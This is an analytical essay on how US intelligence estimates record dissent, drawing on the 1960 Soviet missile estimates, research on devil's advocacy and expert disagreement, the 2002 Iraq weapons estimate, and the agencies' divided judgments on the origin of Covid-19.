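If one agency judges an event "very likely" and another judges it "unlikely", a reader learns less from the average than from a recorded dissent. The midpoints of the official ranges for those terms are 87.5 and 32.5 percent, so the average is 60 percent, which counts as "likely". That may be good enough for a decision she must make today, but neither agency believes it, and it doesn't help her see what to find out next. The estimate could print both the average and the dissent.

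In 1960, US intelligence agencies disagreed over how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would have by mid-1963. The CIA estimated 400. The Army and Navy each dissented with 200, and the Air Force with 700. The average of the four figures, 375, is close to the CIA's and would have hidden that the highest was more than three times the lowest. Because the dissents were recorded by name, readers could also consider that the Air Force wanted more missiles and bombers for itself. When the Soviet Union stopped testing these missiles for about a year from April 1958, the CIA took the pause as a sign of technical trouble, and the Air Force took it as a sign of the opposite. The CIA could then use U-2 spy plane flights to look for the evidence it lacked.

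Printing several views does not ensure that one of them is right. By mid-1963 the Soviet Union was thought to have built only about 100 missiles, fewer than any of the four had predicted.

### Dissenting too much, too little or too vaguely

Kent believed that some dissents were motivated by a service's budget. When the Air Force hoped for money to develop a nuclear-powered aircraft, it dissented from any suggestion that the Soviet Union had little interest in building one. The Navy dissented from even tentative statements that North Vietnam was moving supplies south in coastal boats, because Navy ships were supposed to be stopping them and Navy records showed that nothing got through. Kent did not attribute all of this to cynicism. Army officers who expected a conventional war in Europe to stay conventional, for example, had spent their careers believing that the country's safety depended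 on a large army.

Silencing these agencies would probably not have removed the bias. They would have pressed for softer wording in the main text, where readers could not have told whose interest it served. Naming the agency at least lets a reader discount its view if she knows what it stands to gain. Kent's staff knew which aircraft the Air Force was asking for that year, but a newcomer to the subject might not.

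Agencies sometimes stay silent when they disagree. Carlin writes that dissenting in a footnote is considered bad manners. Analysts are happy to threaten a footnote, but their superiors often lose their nerve, and some agencies keep quiet in the hope that the Bureau of Intelligence and Research will object for them. When the Bureau does object, few of them join it. A single dissent may therefore reflect the doubts of several agencies, and an estimate with no dissents may not have everyone's agreement.

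A simple remedy would be to ask each agency to write down its odds on every key judgment before the meetings begin. Kent polled his colleagues on Yugoslavia only after they had approved the text. If every agency had to state a position, nobody could mistake silence for agreement, and no agency would have to go first. Agencies might still tell each other beforehand what they planned to write.

Agencies also bargain over wording. Kent admitted that representatives who disliked the idea of a footnote would try to get the text changed instead, and that clear sentences became vaguer as the chairman accommodated one objection after another. Carlin hints at a worse problem, in which late changes to the text make a footnote look pointless, so that it disappears at the final meeting with the dispute unresolved. The resulting text can be very bland. According to War on the Rocks, National Security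 Council staff used to write parodies in which the agencies judged with strong confidence that China was a large and important nation in East Asia.

The remedy depends mostly on the person in charge. Kent wanted chairmen to settle small points in the meeting and refuse to compromise on large ones, so that whoever disagreed had to write a dissent. Helms sent drafts back if he thought their agreed language hid a real disagreement. But a tired or hurried chairman has a strong incentive to accept vague wording.

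Some dissents are not worth much. Kent's board once judged that a certain country would almost certainly not side voluntarily with the Soviet Union in a war between the Soviet Union and the United States. One agency said that it probably would, though it had no more evidence than the board. Carlin notes that many footnotes, for lack of space, say only that the text is wrong or the evidence insufficient. A dissent should give the agency's own judgment and the reason for it, and should say so if the reason is a hunch.

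### Assigned and authentic dissenters

If agencies hold back, the Director could order someone to disagree. Colby tried this after the agencies failed to foresee the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. Marchio reports that in January 1974 Colby's deputy for the intelligence community, General Daniel Graham, had one of his staff play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. Graham suggested doing the same for estimates that passed unanimously year after year, and putting the invented dissent in an annex, clearly labelled as artificial.

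A study that November, based on interviews with senior officials, found that most of them opposed the plan. Some thought that an advocate drifts into extreme positions when he and his audience both know he is playing a part. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a contrary view that nobody had grounds to believe. The plan was not carried out. The objections were managers' opinions about a proposal that would have made their own work harder, and nobody had run a trial.

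*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), by Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers, compared groups in which one member argued against the majority. In some groups this person sincerely held the minority view. In others he openly played devil's advocate, and the group knew either that he believed what he was arguing, that he did not, or nothing about his real opinion. People who had faced the sincere dissenter went on to produce more and better solutions than people who had faced any of the three advocates, including the one known to believe what he was saying. In related work, Nemeth and her colleagues found that a devil's advocate could prompt people to think of further arguments for the view they already held.

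Perhaps people search harder for their own mistakes when someone risks being unpopular to disagree with them. These were short laboratory discussions, though, and the participants had no careers or agencies to protect. An assigned advocate may still be useful. Charles Schwenk's *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990) pooled earlier experiments and found that decision-makers did better with a devil's advocate than with unchallenged expert advice.

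A devil's advocate may be worth having while analysts are still drafting. Richard Shryock, who led the agencies' reviews of their own failures, argued in 1974 that this was the proper use, to remind analysts of something they had overlooked or suppressed. But if the advocate's case is printed as a dissent, readers will think an agency believes it. Even some opponents of Colby's plan wanted a worst-case analysis when a mistake by the majority would have very serious consequences. Catastrophic AI risk would meet that condition, but the analysis would need a label that separates it from the agencies' real disagreements.

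### How readers react to disagreement

Readers can lose some trust in experts who disclose a disagreement. In *Conflict Aversion* (1999), Michael Smithson gave people a choice between sources that agreed on something vague and sources that made precise but conflicting statements. People tended to prefer the vague agreement, even when the two were equally informative, and thought the conflicting sources less credible. Many readers might therefore prefer the useless sentence in the nuclear test example.

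Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed many studies in *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* (2020) and found that giving people a numerical range or a probability did not generally harm their trust or other responses, and sometimes helped. Telling them that experts disagreed often did harm. *Public Perceptions of Expert Disagreement* (2017), by Nathan Dieckmann, Branden Johnson and colleagues, suggests one reason. Some people blame such disputes on bias or incompetence, while others attribute them to the world being complicated and partly random. The first group may see a dissent as proof that the experts are incompetent.

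Professionals react to disagreement as well, though not always in the same way. For *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (2011), Laure Cabantous, Denis Hilton and colleagues asked American insurers to set premiums for several hazards. In some cases experts agreed on a range of probabilities, and in others two groups of experts each gave a different precise figure. The insurers charged more in both cases than when the probability was known. For floods and hurricanes they tended to charge most when the experts conflicted, but for house fires they charged more when the experts agreed on a range.

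Intelligence officials are another audience, and there is less evidence about them. Friedman and Zeckhauser's surveys suggest that national security professionals can use divided opinion, and Kissinger asked analysts to state their disagreements clearly. Obama's confusion over bin Laden is weaker evidence against recording dissents, because his advisers gave him numbers without clearly explaining why they differed.

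The loss of trust is a real drawback, especially if a government publishes the estimate. But hiding the split only postpones that loss, because dissents leak and events expose false unanimity. Some loss of trust is appropriate when experts are divided. An estimate should not, however, make a lone objection look like an even split. The agencies can prevent this by printing how many of them hold each view, as they did over the origin of Covid-19.

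## What went wrong in the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons?

Three agencies recorded objections to parts of the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, and they were closer to the truth than the majority on each point they disputed. The estimate was still wrong about almost everything important, and no agency dissented from its judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had made chemical and biological weapons and had come closer to a nuclear one than any intelligence service knew. United Nations inspectors spent the seven years after the war uncovering and dismantling these programmes. They left in December 1998, after Saddam Hussein had blocked their work. By mid-2002 the Bush administration was arguing that he had restarted the programmes and that the United States might have to invade, which it did in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which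 searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had not tried to restart its nuclear programme after 1991. It found no stockpiles of biological weapons and no substantial stockpiles of chemical ones.

Two official inquiries examined how the agencies had got this wrong. Staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee interviewed more than 200 people and compared the estimate with the underlying intelligence for the committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). President Bush appointed the other inquiry, the WMD Commission, led by the former senator Charles Robb and the judge Laurence Silberman. Its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) opens with a letter in which the commissioners told him that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

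### Three weeks in September

In September 2002, with a vote on war approaching, senators on the intelligence committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's unconventional weapons. The agencies had never written one devoted to that subject, and their last thorough joint assessment dated from December 2000. *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's report, lists the senators' letters. Richard Durbin wrote to George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, on 9 September and also asked for an unclassified summary. Bob Graham, then the committee's chairman, wrote the next day, and two more senators followed within a week. At a hearing on 17 September, another senator remarked that the president had no such estimate to read, and Tenet replied that he saw the president six mornings a week.

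Tenet's instructions had reached the National Intelligence Officer for strategic and nuclear programmes by the morning of 12 September. Four National Intelligence Officers shared the work. Because they had so little time, they took much of the wording from papers the agencies had already issued. They sent out a draft on 23 September, spent 25 September meeting the agencies' analysts, and sent out a second draft the next day. The Board approved the estimate on 1 October, 22 days after Durbin's letter, and the Council printed it the same day. The Council's vice chairman told the committee's staff that even 60 days would be very fast.

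The Council saved time by skipping its usual review by colleagues and outside experts, even though the State and Energy departments had been disputing the main evidence for a nuclear programme for more than a year. The vice chairman did not think skipping the review had mattered. He said outsiders would have been an "amen chorus" because nobody held a different view. He may well have been right about the outsiders he would have invited, but there were different views inside the government.

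### What the agencies judged, and how sure they were

The estimate was more than 90 pages long. The White House declassified its opening summary in July 2003. The summary, which appears in the National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments* (2002), ended with confidence ratings for some of the judgments.

| Judgment | Confidence | Dissent | What investigators later concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq has chemical and biological weapons | High | None | No biological stockpiles and no substantial chemical ones |
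| Iraq is continuing, and in some areas expanding, its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes | High | State Department, on the nuclear programme | Largely right on missiles, wrong on the rest |
| Iraq has no nuclear weapon yet but is likely to have one by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate | State Department | Iraq had not tried to restart the programme |
| Iraq is developing an unmanned aircraft, probably to deliver biological agents | Not rated | Air Force | Wrong |
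| When Saddam would use such weapons, and whether he would attack the United States or arm al-Qaeda | Low | None | He had no such stockpiles to use |

The agencies also had high confidence that they were failing to detect parts of Iraq's weapons programmes. They had reason to believe this, since Iraq had hidden a great deal before 1991. But their main admission of ignorance then suggested a larger threat than the one they described. They did not explain that there might be no hidden activity to detect.

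The ratings also don't follow the usual difference between secrets and mysteries. Whether Iraq had stockpiles was a secret, and the agencies gave a wrong answer with high confidence. How Saddam would respond to an invasion was closer to a mystery, and the agencies admitted they knew little by rating their confidence low. That question mattered a great deal for the decision on war. They thought Saddam was avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States for now, but would probably attempt them if he feared his regime was about to fall.

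### The dissents

The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research disagreed with the judgment that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. It accepted that Saddam still wanted nuclear weapons and was probably making at least a limited effort to keep the means of building them. It wrote that Iraq might have a comprehensive programme, but that the evidence did not make a "compelling case" for one. The bureau therefore refused to predict when Iraq might have a bomb.

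The bureau's other dissent concerned uranium. The agencies wrote on page 24 that Iraq was "vigorously trying" to obtain uranium ore and yellowcake, a refined form of natural uranium, and cited a foreign service's report of a possible deal with Niger for up to 500 tons. The bureau called the claims about Africa "highly dubious", but it did so on page 84, at the end of an annex about aluminium tubes, where an official who read only the passage on uranium would have missed it. Several months later the agencies concluded that the Niger reporting was based on forged documents and withdrew it.

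Aluminium tubes were the most important evidence for a nuclear programme. In early 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength tubes, 81 millimetres across. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought they were for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the form of uranium a bomb needs. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's centrifuge experts, thought they were for artillery rockets. Its experts considered the tubes too narrow and their walls too thick for good centrifuges. Iraq also wanted enough tubes for at least 100,000 centrifuges, and no country secretly building a bomb had ever run so many.

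The Department of Energy nevertheless agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It pointed to Iraq's purchases of magnets and other equipment, its apparent efforts to reassemble its nuclear scientists, activity at suspect sites, and the reports about uranium from Africa. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, no other agency gave the African reports significant weight. The department understood the tubes best, and its dissent was a good guide to them, but it reached the wrong conclusion about the programme as a whole, partly by relying on evidence that turned out to be forged.

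The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented on the unmanned aircraft, arguing in a footnote that its small size suggested it was mainly for reconnaissance, though it could carry chemical or biological agents. The Senate Intelligence Committee thought the footnote reflected the intelligence better than the main text did. Doubt was also wider than this single dissent showed. A State Department analyst who shared it told the committee's staff that his bureau had probably failed to join the footnote because the process moved so quickly.

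### Why the majority misread the tubes

The agencies could have settled the argument over the tubes with facts they already had or could easily get. In 1996 Iraq told international inspectors about a rocket, the Nasser 81, whose tubes had the same dimensions and alloy. The Energy Department had described the rocket in detail in August 2001.

The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional weapons, nevertheless judged the tubes a poor choice for rockets. This judgment made the CIA's analysts more confident that the tubes were for centrifuges. The center's two main rocket analysts later said they had not known the Nasser 81's dimensions. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency refused in early September 2002 because it had already decided what the tubes were for.

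Analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency also interpreted almost any fact as support for their theory. They took the price Iraq paid, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign that the purchase was a high priority, although an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for tubes made to looser specifications. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, they called this a cover story. By that reasoning, nothing Iraq said could have lowered the probability of a nuclear programme.

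At the coordination meeting, the agencies responsible for intercepted communications and satellite images sided with the CIA, which allowed the key judgments to refer to what "most agencies" believed. But those two agencies specialised in neither rockets nor centrifuges, so their support added little evidence about what the tubes were for. Readers needed to know which agencies had examined the question closely, as well as how many were on each side. The estimate named the Energy Department, which helped readers who knew its expertise, but it would have been better to explain that the government's centrifuge specialists had rejected the centrifuge theory.

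The estimate did at least bring the dispute to senior officials' attention. Tenet told the committee he had not known about it until the estimate was being drafted, although analysts had argued about the tubes since the spring of 2001. He also said he did not expect to hear about such disagreements before the agencies came together to write an estimate. Before the estimate, the president had relied largely on papers by CIA analysts, which described opposing views in the CIA's words.

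### The error that nobody disputed

The agencies wrote that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons". They judged that Saddam had probably stocked 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agents, much of it added in the previous year, and that all the main parts of his biological weapons programme were active. They saw an even chance that the programme included smallpox. No agency dissented from these conclusions.

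The analysts had reasons for suspicion. Iraq had used chemical weapons, lied to inspectors and never fully accounted for its old stocks. It was buying materials that had both civilian and military uses, and it had the technical skill to make the weapons. The Senate Intelligence Committee thought analysts could reasonably have concluded that Iraq might still have some, but that they did not know enough to write that it did. Most of what they knew dated from before 1991.

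In interviews for *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, some CIA analysts told the Senate Intelligence Committee's staff that "we assess" or "we judge" should have come before the estimate's claim about Iraq's chemical and biological weapons. But the analysts would not have changed the conclusion.

The right to dissent could not help here, because every agency held the same mistaken belief. When no agency dissents, the agencies may have examined the evidence separately and found it convincing, or they may all have started from the same assumption. To tell which, readers need to know what evidence each agency used and whether anyone looked for an innocent explanation.

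### Curveball

The agencies' claim that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons depended mainly on a story made up by one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball. A foreign intelligence service held and questioned him, and the American agencies had no direct access to him. The Defense Department's human intelligence service translated his reports and passed them on without checking whether he was reliable. CIA analysts believed him largely because his story fitted what they already thought.

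Curveball's behaviour gave early warning signs, but the CIA's clandestine service did not send its cables about his credibility to most of the biological weapons analysts at other agencies. Those analysts therefore could not record a dissent based on the doubts in the cables. Serious doubts emerged after the estimate, but nobody passed them to Secretary of State Colin Powell, who was trying to remove weak claims from his February 2003 speech to the United Nations. The CIA first got access to Curveball in March 2004 and then rejected his account, according to The Nation's *Bush Threw Us a 'Curveball'*.

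The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* reports the commission's finding that Curveball also affected judgments on subjects he claimed to know nothing about. If analysts are more confident that Iraq has chemical weapons because they believe it has biological ones, the same defector supports both judgments. A reader who treats the two judgments as separate signs of a secret arsenal then counts his testimony twice.

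Suppose an official thinks Iraq is as likely to have mobile laboratories as not, which gives odds of 1 to 1. She then learns that a source says Iraq has them, and she judges that he is four times as likely to say so if it is true as if it is false. She multiplies the odds by four and gets 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 percent.

Now suppose three agencies each tell her, in separate papers, that Iraq has the laboratories. If each paper relies on a separate source of the same quality, she multiplies by four three times, which brings the odds to 64 to 1, or about 98 percent. But if all three agencies are repeating one source, the second and third papers add nothing, and the probability is still 80 percent. If she treated the papers as independent, she would put the chance of error at about one in 65 when it is one in five.

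Doubts about the source should lower the figure further. Suppose an honest informant would report the laboratories 80 percent of the time if they existed and 20 percent of the time if they did not, while a fabricator would always report them. If the official thinks the source is equally likely to be honest or a fabricator, she should expect to hear his claim 90 percent of the time if the laboratories exist and 60 percent of the time if they don't. If she started at even odds, his claim raises the odds that they exist to only 3 to 2, or 60 percent. She would learn more by checking his story than by reading more papers that repeat it.

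The WMD Commission found a similar effect in the president's daily briefings, where a series of short items on the same subject looked like growing confirmation even when every item came from one source. The Defense Intelligence Agency had also distributed reports from another informant and later learned that he was a fabricator. It failed to stop others from relying on him, and his information still appeared in the estimate and Powell's speech.

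### Old assumptions treated as findings

In November 1990 the agencies judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had been much closer to having one, and they did not want to underestimate Saddam again.

For years the agencies described the evidence fairly carefully. In 1997 a joint committee estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce enough material for a bomb, but noted that there was no firm evidence that it had begun. As late as December 2000 the agencies thought that Iraq had not taken major steps to rebuild its nuclear programme. They changed their minds after learning in 2001 that Iraq was trying to buy aluminium tubes.

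The commission thought it reasonable to begin with the hypothesis that Iraq still had weapons and wanted more. But analysts gradually stopped testing that hypothesis and began to require proof that Iraq had no weapons. They had also lost their best source of information when the inspectors left. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that after 1998 the agencies had no human source inside Iraq reporting on these weapons. Analysts relied on satellite pictures, scraps of information about purchases, and people who had left the country.

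The assumption also shaped what the agencies collected. Intelligence officers had instructions to find out where the weapons were and how many Iraq was making, but not whether it had any. Analysts valued informants who described active programmes, and tended to assume that those who denied the weapons existed were lying or ignorant. More informants could not easily have corrected the mistake if the agencies believed only those who agreed with them.

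Analysts also read Iraq's secrecy as evidence of guilt. Iraq often bought goods through front companies, and analysts argued that it would not need to hide legitimate purchases. But it bought plenty of harmless goods the same way, because United Nations approval was slow and often refused, and because secret deals gave officials a chance to take money. If Iraq would have used front companies with or without weapons programs, analysts could infer very little from their use.

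The agencies had methods for challenging assumptions, such as assigning a team to argue the other side, but the committee found no sign that anyone had used them to test the basic assumption that Iraq had active programmes. The CIA did hire contractors to look at the tubes, but it gave them only its own information and they finished in a day.

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. They found no evidence of biological weapons work at an institute that the agencies had named as a suspected production site, and nuclear inspectors concluded that Iraq's account of the tubes fitted what they saw. The inspections were probably the agencies' best chance to correct the estimate before the war, but many analysts decided that Iraq had fooled the inspectors, and the agencies did not correct it.

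### Judgments built on other judgments

The estimate's claim about chemical weapons rested on a chain of inferences. Analysts thought that a type of tanker truck could be a sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. Largely because they had seen such a truck, they judged that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. From these apparent movements they concluded that Iraq had restarted production and added much of its stockpile within the past year. The Senate Intelligence Committee called this "layering". It faulted the agencies for failing to carry the uncertainty from each inference into the next, not for building one inference on another.

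Each step may look sound on its own while the whole chain is weak. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the truck is involved with chemical weapons. If it is, there is an 80 percent chance that Iraq is moving them between sites, and if Iraq is moving them, an 80 percent chance that they are new. The probability that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. This figure measures only the support the truck gave for new production, since Iraq might have been making chemical weapons even if the truck had nothing to do with them. An analyst who treated the first two steps as settled would have put that support at 80 percent.

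### Did haste cause the failure?

Several analysts thought the rush had damaged the estimate. An Energy Department analyst said the process, which normally took four to six months, had lacked the usual "good scientific debate". A CIA nuclear analyst regretted that nobody had added a caveat to the sentence about uranium from Africa. A State Department analyst thought the agencies had failed to make the key judgments match the more careful main text. He considered this especially serious because many readers read only the key judgments.

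Most of the analysts said more time would not have changed their basic judgments, and the Senate Intelligence Committee agreed that haste had not caused the estimate's fundamental flaws. Much of the text came from papers the agencies had written at a normal pace. The agencies had been arguing about the purpose of Iraq's aluminum tubes for about eighteen months, and they already knew Curveball's story.

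Haste probably led to the missing caveats, the unpolished summary and at least one missing dissent. These flaws matter in a document that senators will read just before a vote. Avoiding the larger errors would have required somebody to question the shared assumption. Three more months of coordination among people who all held it might have improved the estimate's writing without changing its conclusions.

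### What the public and Congress read

The CIA published an unclassified white paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, on 4 October 2002. The secret estimate began, "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, but the white paper's opening left out "We judge that" and so presented the agencies' opinion as fact. The Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* underlines the words in the July 2003 release of the estimate's key judgements that were missing from the white paper.

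The National Security Archive's *CIA Whites Out Controversial Estimate on Iraq Weapons* (2004) says the white paper left out caveats, hedged language and dissents. For example, it omitted the Air Force's objection to the claim about unmanned aircraft. The white paper did mention that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but it did not name their agencies, so the public could not learn that these specialists included the government's leading centrifuge experts.

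The House voted to authorise the use of force on 10 October, and the Senate followed early the next morning. Members of Congress could read the classified estimate in a secure room, but few seem to have done so. The Washington Post reported in 2004, citing congressional aides who guarded the copies, that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond the five-page summary. Some other senators later said they had read it too, so the exact number is uncertain.

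Anyone who read only the classified summary would have seen the State Department's dissent on the nuclear programme and the Air Force's on the aircraft, but not the comment on page 84 about uranium from Africa. The public could not see any of this until July 2003, four months after the invasion. The National Security Archive requested the whole estimate, and in June 2004 the CIA released 93 pages, only 14 of which contained any text. A fuller version was public by March 2015, when Business Insider published *Here's the full version of the CIA's 2002 intelligence assessment on WMD*.

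### Was the conclusion reasonable?

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University who had studied earlier intelligence failures for the CIA, criticised the official inquiries in *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006). He agreed that the agencies had done poor work and had been far too certain. But he thought that, given Iraq's history and behaviour, the belief that it had active weapons programmes was more plausible at the time than any alternative. Better analysis, he argued, would have made the agencies less confident but would not have led them to the right answer.

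Jervis also objected to the inquiries' method. The inquiries began with a failure and looked for bad habits that might explain it, such as fitting new evidence to old beliefs. But analysts also fit evidence this way when they are right. To show that the habit caused the error, the inquiries would have had to compare Iraq with cases the agencies got right.

The inquiries differed on whether the agencies' errors were reasonable. Pat Roberts, the Senate committee's Republican chairman, called the assessments unreasonable as well as wrong. His committee's report was milder in places, and accepted that Iraq's past behaviour made it reasonable to think that Iraq had kept weapons. The WMD Commission did not blame the agencies for failing to learn what only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew, but it thought the agencies could have been "less wrong" and much more open about their ignorance.

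Jervis seems right about chemical and biological weapons. Even without Curveball's story and the tanker truck, Iraq's old stocks were missing and Saddam was acting as if he had something to hide. A careful estimate might have said that Iraq probably had some chemical weapons, but that the agencies had almost no direct evidence of them.

His argument is weaker for the tubes. The agencies could have found that the tubes matched Iraq's rockets, so better analysis should have given the right answer about their purpose. But that might not have changed the conclusion about the nuclear programme. The Energy Department was right about the tubes and still thought Iraq was rebuilding the programme, while the State Department's bureau said only that the evidence was inadequate.

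Lower confidence would still have mattered to a president or a senator. Someone told that Iraq has chemical weapons has little reason to wait, but if the agencies only suspect it, based on old evidence and a defector they have never met, there is good reason to give the inspectors more time. Nobody can know whether Congress would have voted differently.

### The dispute over politicization

Both inquiries looked for politicization, the bending of an intelligence judgment to suit a policy or a superior, and reported finding no evidence that political pressure caused the errors. Analysts unanimously told the commission that pressure had not led them to change a judgment.

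Critics answered that the inquiries had been too narrow. The White House refused to let the Senate committee see the president's daily briefings on Iraq. Three Democrats on the committee argued in a statement added to its report that the report did not properly describe the pressure on analysts, whose superiors had already announced their conclusions in public. The commission could read the briefings, but its report, quoted in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*, explains that it had no authority to investigate how policymakers had used intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a research institute in Washington, had compared the pre-war assessments with what inspectors found, and thought that the pressure appeared to have been "unusually intense".

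The commission recommended that policymakers push the agencies harder, sometimes to the point of discomfort. In *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005), the Carnegie Endowment replied that nobody could judge this advice without knowing whether the White House had already pushed too hard. The commission wanted policymakers to make analysts explain their evidence, what they didn't know and the alternatives, which is different from pressing them for a particular conclusion. But analysts may find it hard to tell the difference if officials ask searching questions only about the answers they dislike.

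Jervis doubted that politics explained the main error. The agencies had believed in Iraq's weapons before Bush took office, and so had the intelligence services of countries that opposed the war. The administration wanted a stronger answer on Saddam's supposed alliance with al-Qaeda, but the CIA largely resisted. Still, Jervis thought the political climate had discouraged analysts from reconsidering their views, especially once the inspectors were back in Iraq and finding nothing.

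Paul Pillar, the National Intelligence Officer for the Near East and South Asia from 2000 to 2005, wrote in 2006 that analysts had felt consistent pressure in one direction and might have yielded to it without noticing. Interviews are a poor test of that, because people cannot report an influence they were unaware of. The evidence is consistent with the agencies having reached their belief about Iraq's weapons largely on their own, with political pressure making it harder to question. It does not support the stronger claim that officials ordered analysts to invent it.

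### The reforms

Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December 2004, mainly because of the attacks of 11 September 2001, but several of its provisions dealt with failures over Iraq. The act separated the leadership of the intelligence community from that of the CIA, which addressed the Senate committee's complaint that Tenet had often acted only as head of his own agency. It also made the new Director of National Intelligence responsible for ensuring that agencies carried out alternative analysis where appropriate. The director had to appoint someone to check the quality and objectivity of finished reports, and someone to hear analysts' complaints about politicization.

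The commission made 74 recommendations three months later. It urged Bush to support the new Director against the CIA and the Defense Department, which it expected to resist him, and to rethink the daily briefings. It also thought the agencies should have had a common rule for recalling reports from a source who turned out to be a fabricator, so that analysts would stop using them.

The National Intelligence Council also changed its own procedures, requiring collecting agencies to vouch for their sources. Directive 203, first issued in 2007, set common standards for expressing uncertainty. The agencies changed their judgment about Iran that year, which showed the effect the new procedures could have. The Director's office kept the confidence levels and dissents when it published the key judgments of the Iran estimate.

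## What happened when the agencies judged the origin of Covid-19?

The intelligence agencies and scientists studied the origin of Covid-19 at the same time. The first known cluster of cases appeared in December 2019 in Wuhan, a Chinese city where markets sold live wild animals. The city also has the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which has experimented on coronaviruses and probably keeps one of the world's largest collections of bat samples. An infected animal may have passed the virus to someone with no link to research, or a researcher may have caught it at work. Readers can use the case to compare what the agencies and the scientists were able to find out and how each group dealt with disagreement, but they cannot judge which group had the better method because the origin remains disputed.

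In May 2021 President Biden gave the agencies 90 days to review the evidence, and the National Intelligence Council led the work. The resulting report had the main features of a National Intelligence Estimate, including confidence levels and a statement of who disagreed, though it was not formally one.

### The positions, agency by agency

According to ODNI's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID 19 Origins*, published that August, the agencies agreed that the virus was not a biological weapon, that it first infected people no later than November 2019, and that Chinese officials had not known about it before the outbreak. They also agreed that an animal origin and a laboratory origin were both plausible, but disagreed over which was more likely. The table shows how their positions have changed, with confidence levels where these are public.

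| Agency | August 2021 | June 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council | Animal, low confidence | Animal | Animal |
| Four unnamed agencies | Animal, low confidence | Animal | Animal |
| Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | Laboratory, moderate confidence | Laboratory | Laboratory, moderate confidence |
| Department of Energy | Undecided | Laboratory | Laboratory, low confidence |
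| CIA | Undecided | Undecided | Laboratory, low confidence |
| One unnamed agency | Undecided | Undecided | Not public |

The 2021 summary named the Council but none of the agencies. The New York Times identified the FBI as the one agency that favoured a laboratory origin, according to The China Project's *COVID origins*. In 2023 Congress ordered the Director to declassify what the agencies knew about the Wuhan institute, and the resulting report, ODNI (2023), named the FBI, the CIA and the Department of Energy. The Energy Department had by then moved from undecided to favouring a laboratory origin. But the report left out the confidence levels, so readers could not tell that the FBI was surer than the Energy Department.

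The CIA changed its position in January 2025, and a Council memo of 17 January recorded the change. ODNI released the memo in June 2026 because U.S. Right to Know, a nonprofit group, sued for it. The group's account, *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*, reports that four agencies and the Council still favoured an animal origin. Two agencies had changed their confidence in some judgments because of new reporting, but ODNI blacked out their names. A less redacted version followed in November. In *The Lab-Leak Memos*, Hart argues for a laboratory origin but quotes the newly visible sentence that describes the CIA's confidence as low.

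As far as the public can tell, five bodies favour an animal origin and three a laboratory origin. This count is a poor guide to the evidence, because four of the five that favour an animal origin are unnamed and readers can't tell whether they employ virologists or mostly analyse satellite pictures. Readers of the Iraq estimate could at least see that the Energy Department doubted the centrifuge theory.

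The fifth body was the Council, which was coordinating the work. A letter from two senators (Paul, Johnson and Erdman, 2026) encloses sworn testimony critical of the Council by James Erdman, a CIA officer who reviewed the records for a later Director. Erdman testified that the Council's position rested on a vote among its team, that no other document justified it, and that a senior officer there had admitted that the Council did not normally take a position of its own. The CIA called his testimony "dishonest political theater". If he is right about the vote, the Council's position should add little weight to that of the four agencies.

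### Opposite conclusions from much the same evidence

In 2021 the agencies that favoured an animal origin pointed to the many ways people could have been exposed to an infected animal, and to the fact that Chinese officials did not know about the virus before the outbreak. The FBI stressed that research on coronaviruses is inherently risky. ODNI attributed the disagreement largely to differences in how agencies weighed secret reporting and scientific publications, and to gaps in both.

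An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone misreading a document. Two agencies start at even odds between an animal origin and a laboratory origin. The first thinks the published studies favour an animal origin by 4 to 1 and the secret reporting favours a laboratory by 2 to 1, so it ends at 2 to 1 for an animal origin, or 67 percent. The second trusts the studies less, because China controlled the early data, and thinks they favour an animal origin by only 1.5 to 1. It trusts the secret reporting more and thinks it favours a laboratory by 3 to 1, so it ends at 2 to 1 for a laboratory. An official who saw these figures would know to ask how far the early Chinese data can be trusted, but the agencies published no figures like these.

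The evidence had large gaps. The agencies had no clinical samples from the earliest cases. The virus's two closest known relatives are about 96 and 97 percent similar to it, while a direct ancestor would probably be more than 99 percent similar. ODNI reported no indication that the Wuhan institute had held one, and nobody has found one in an animal.

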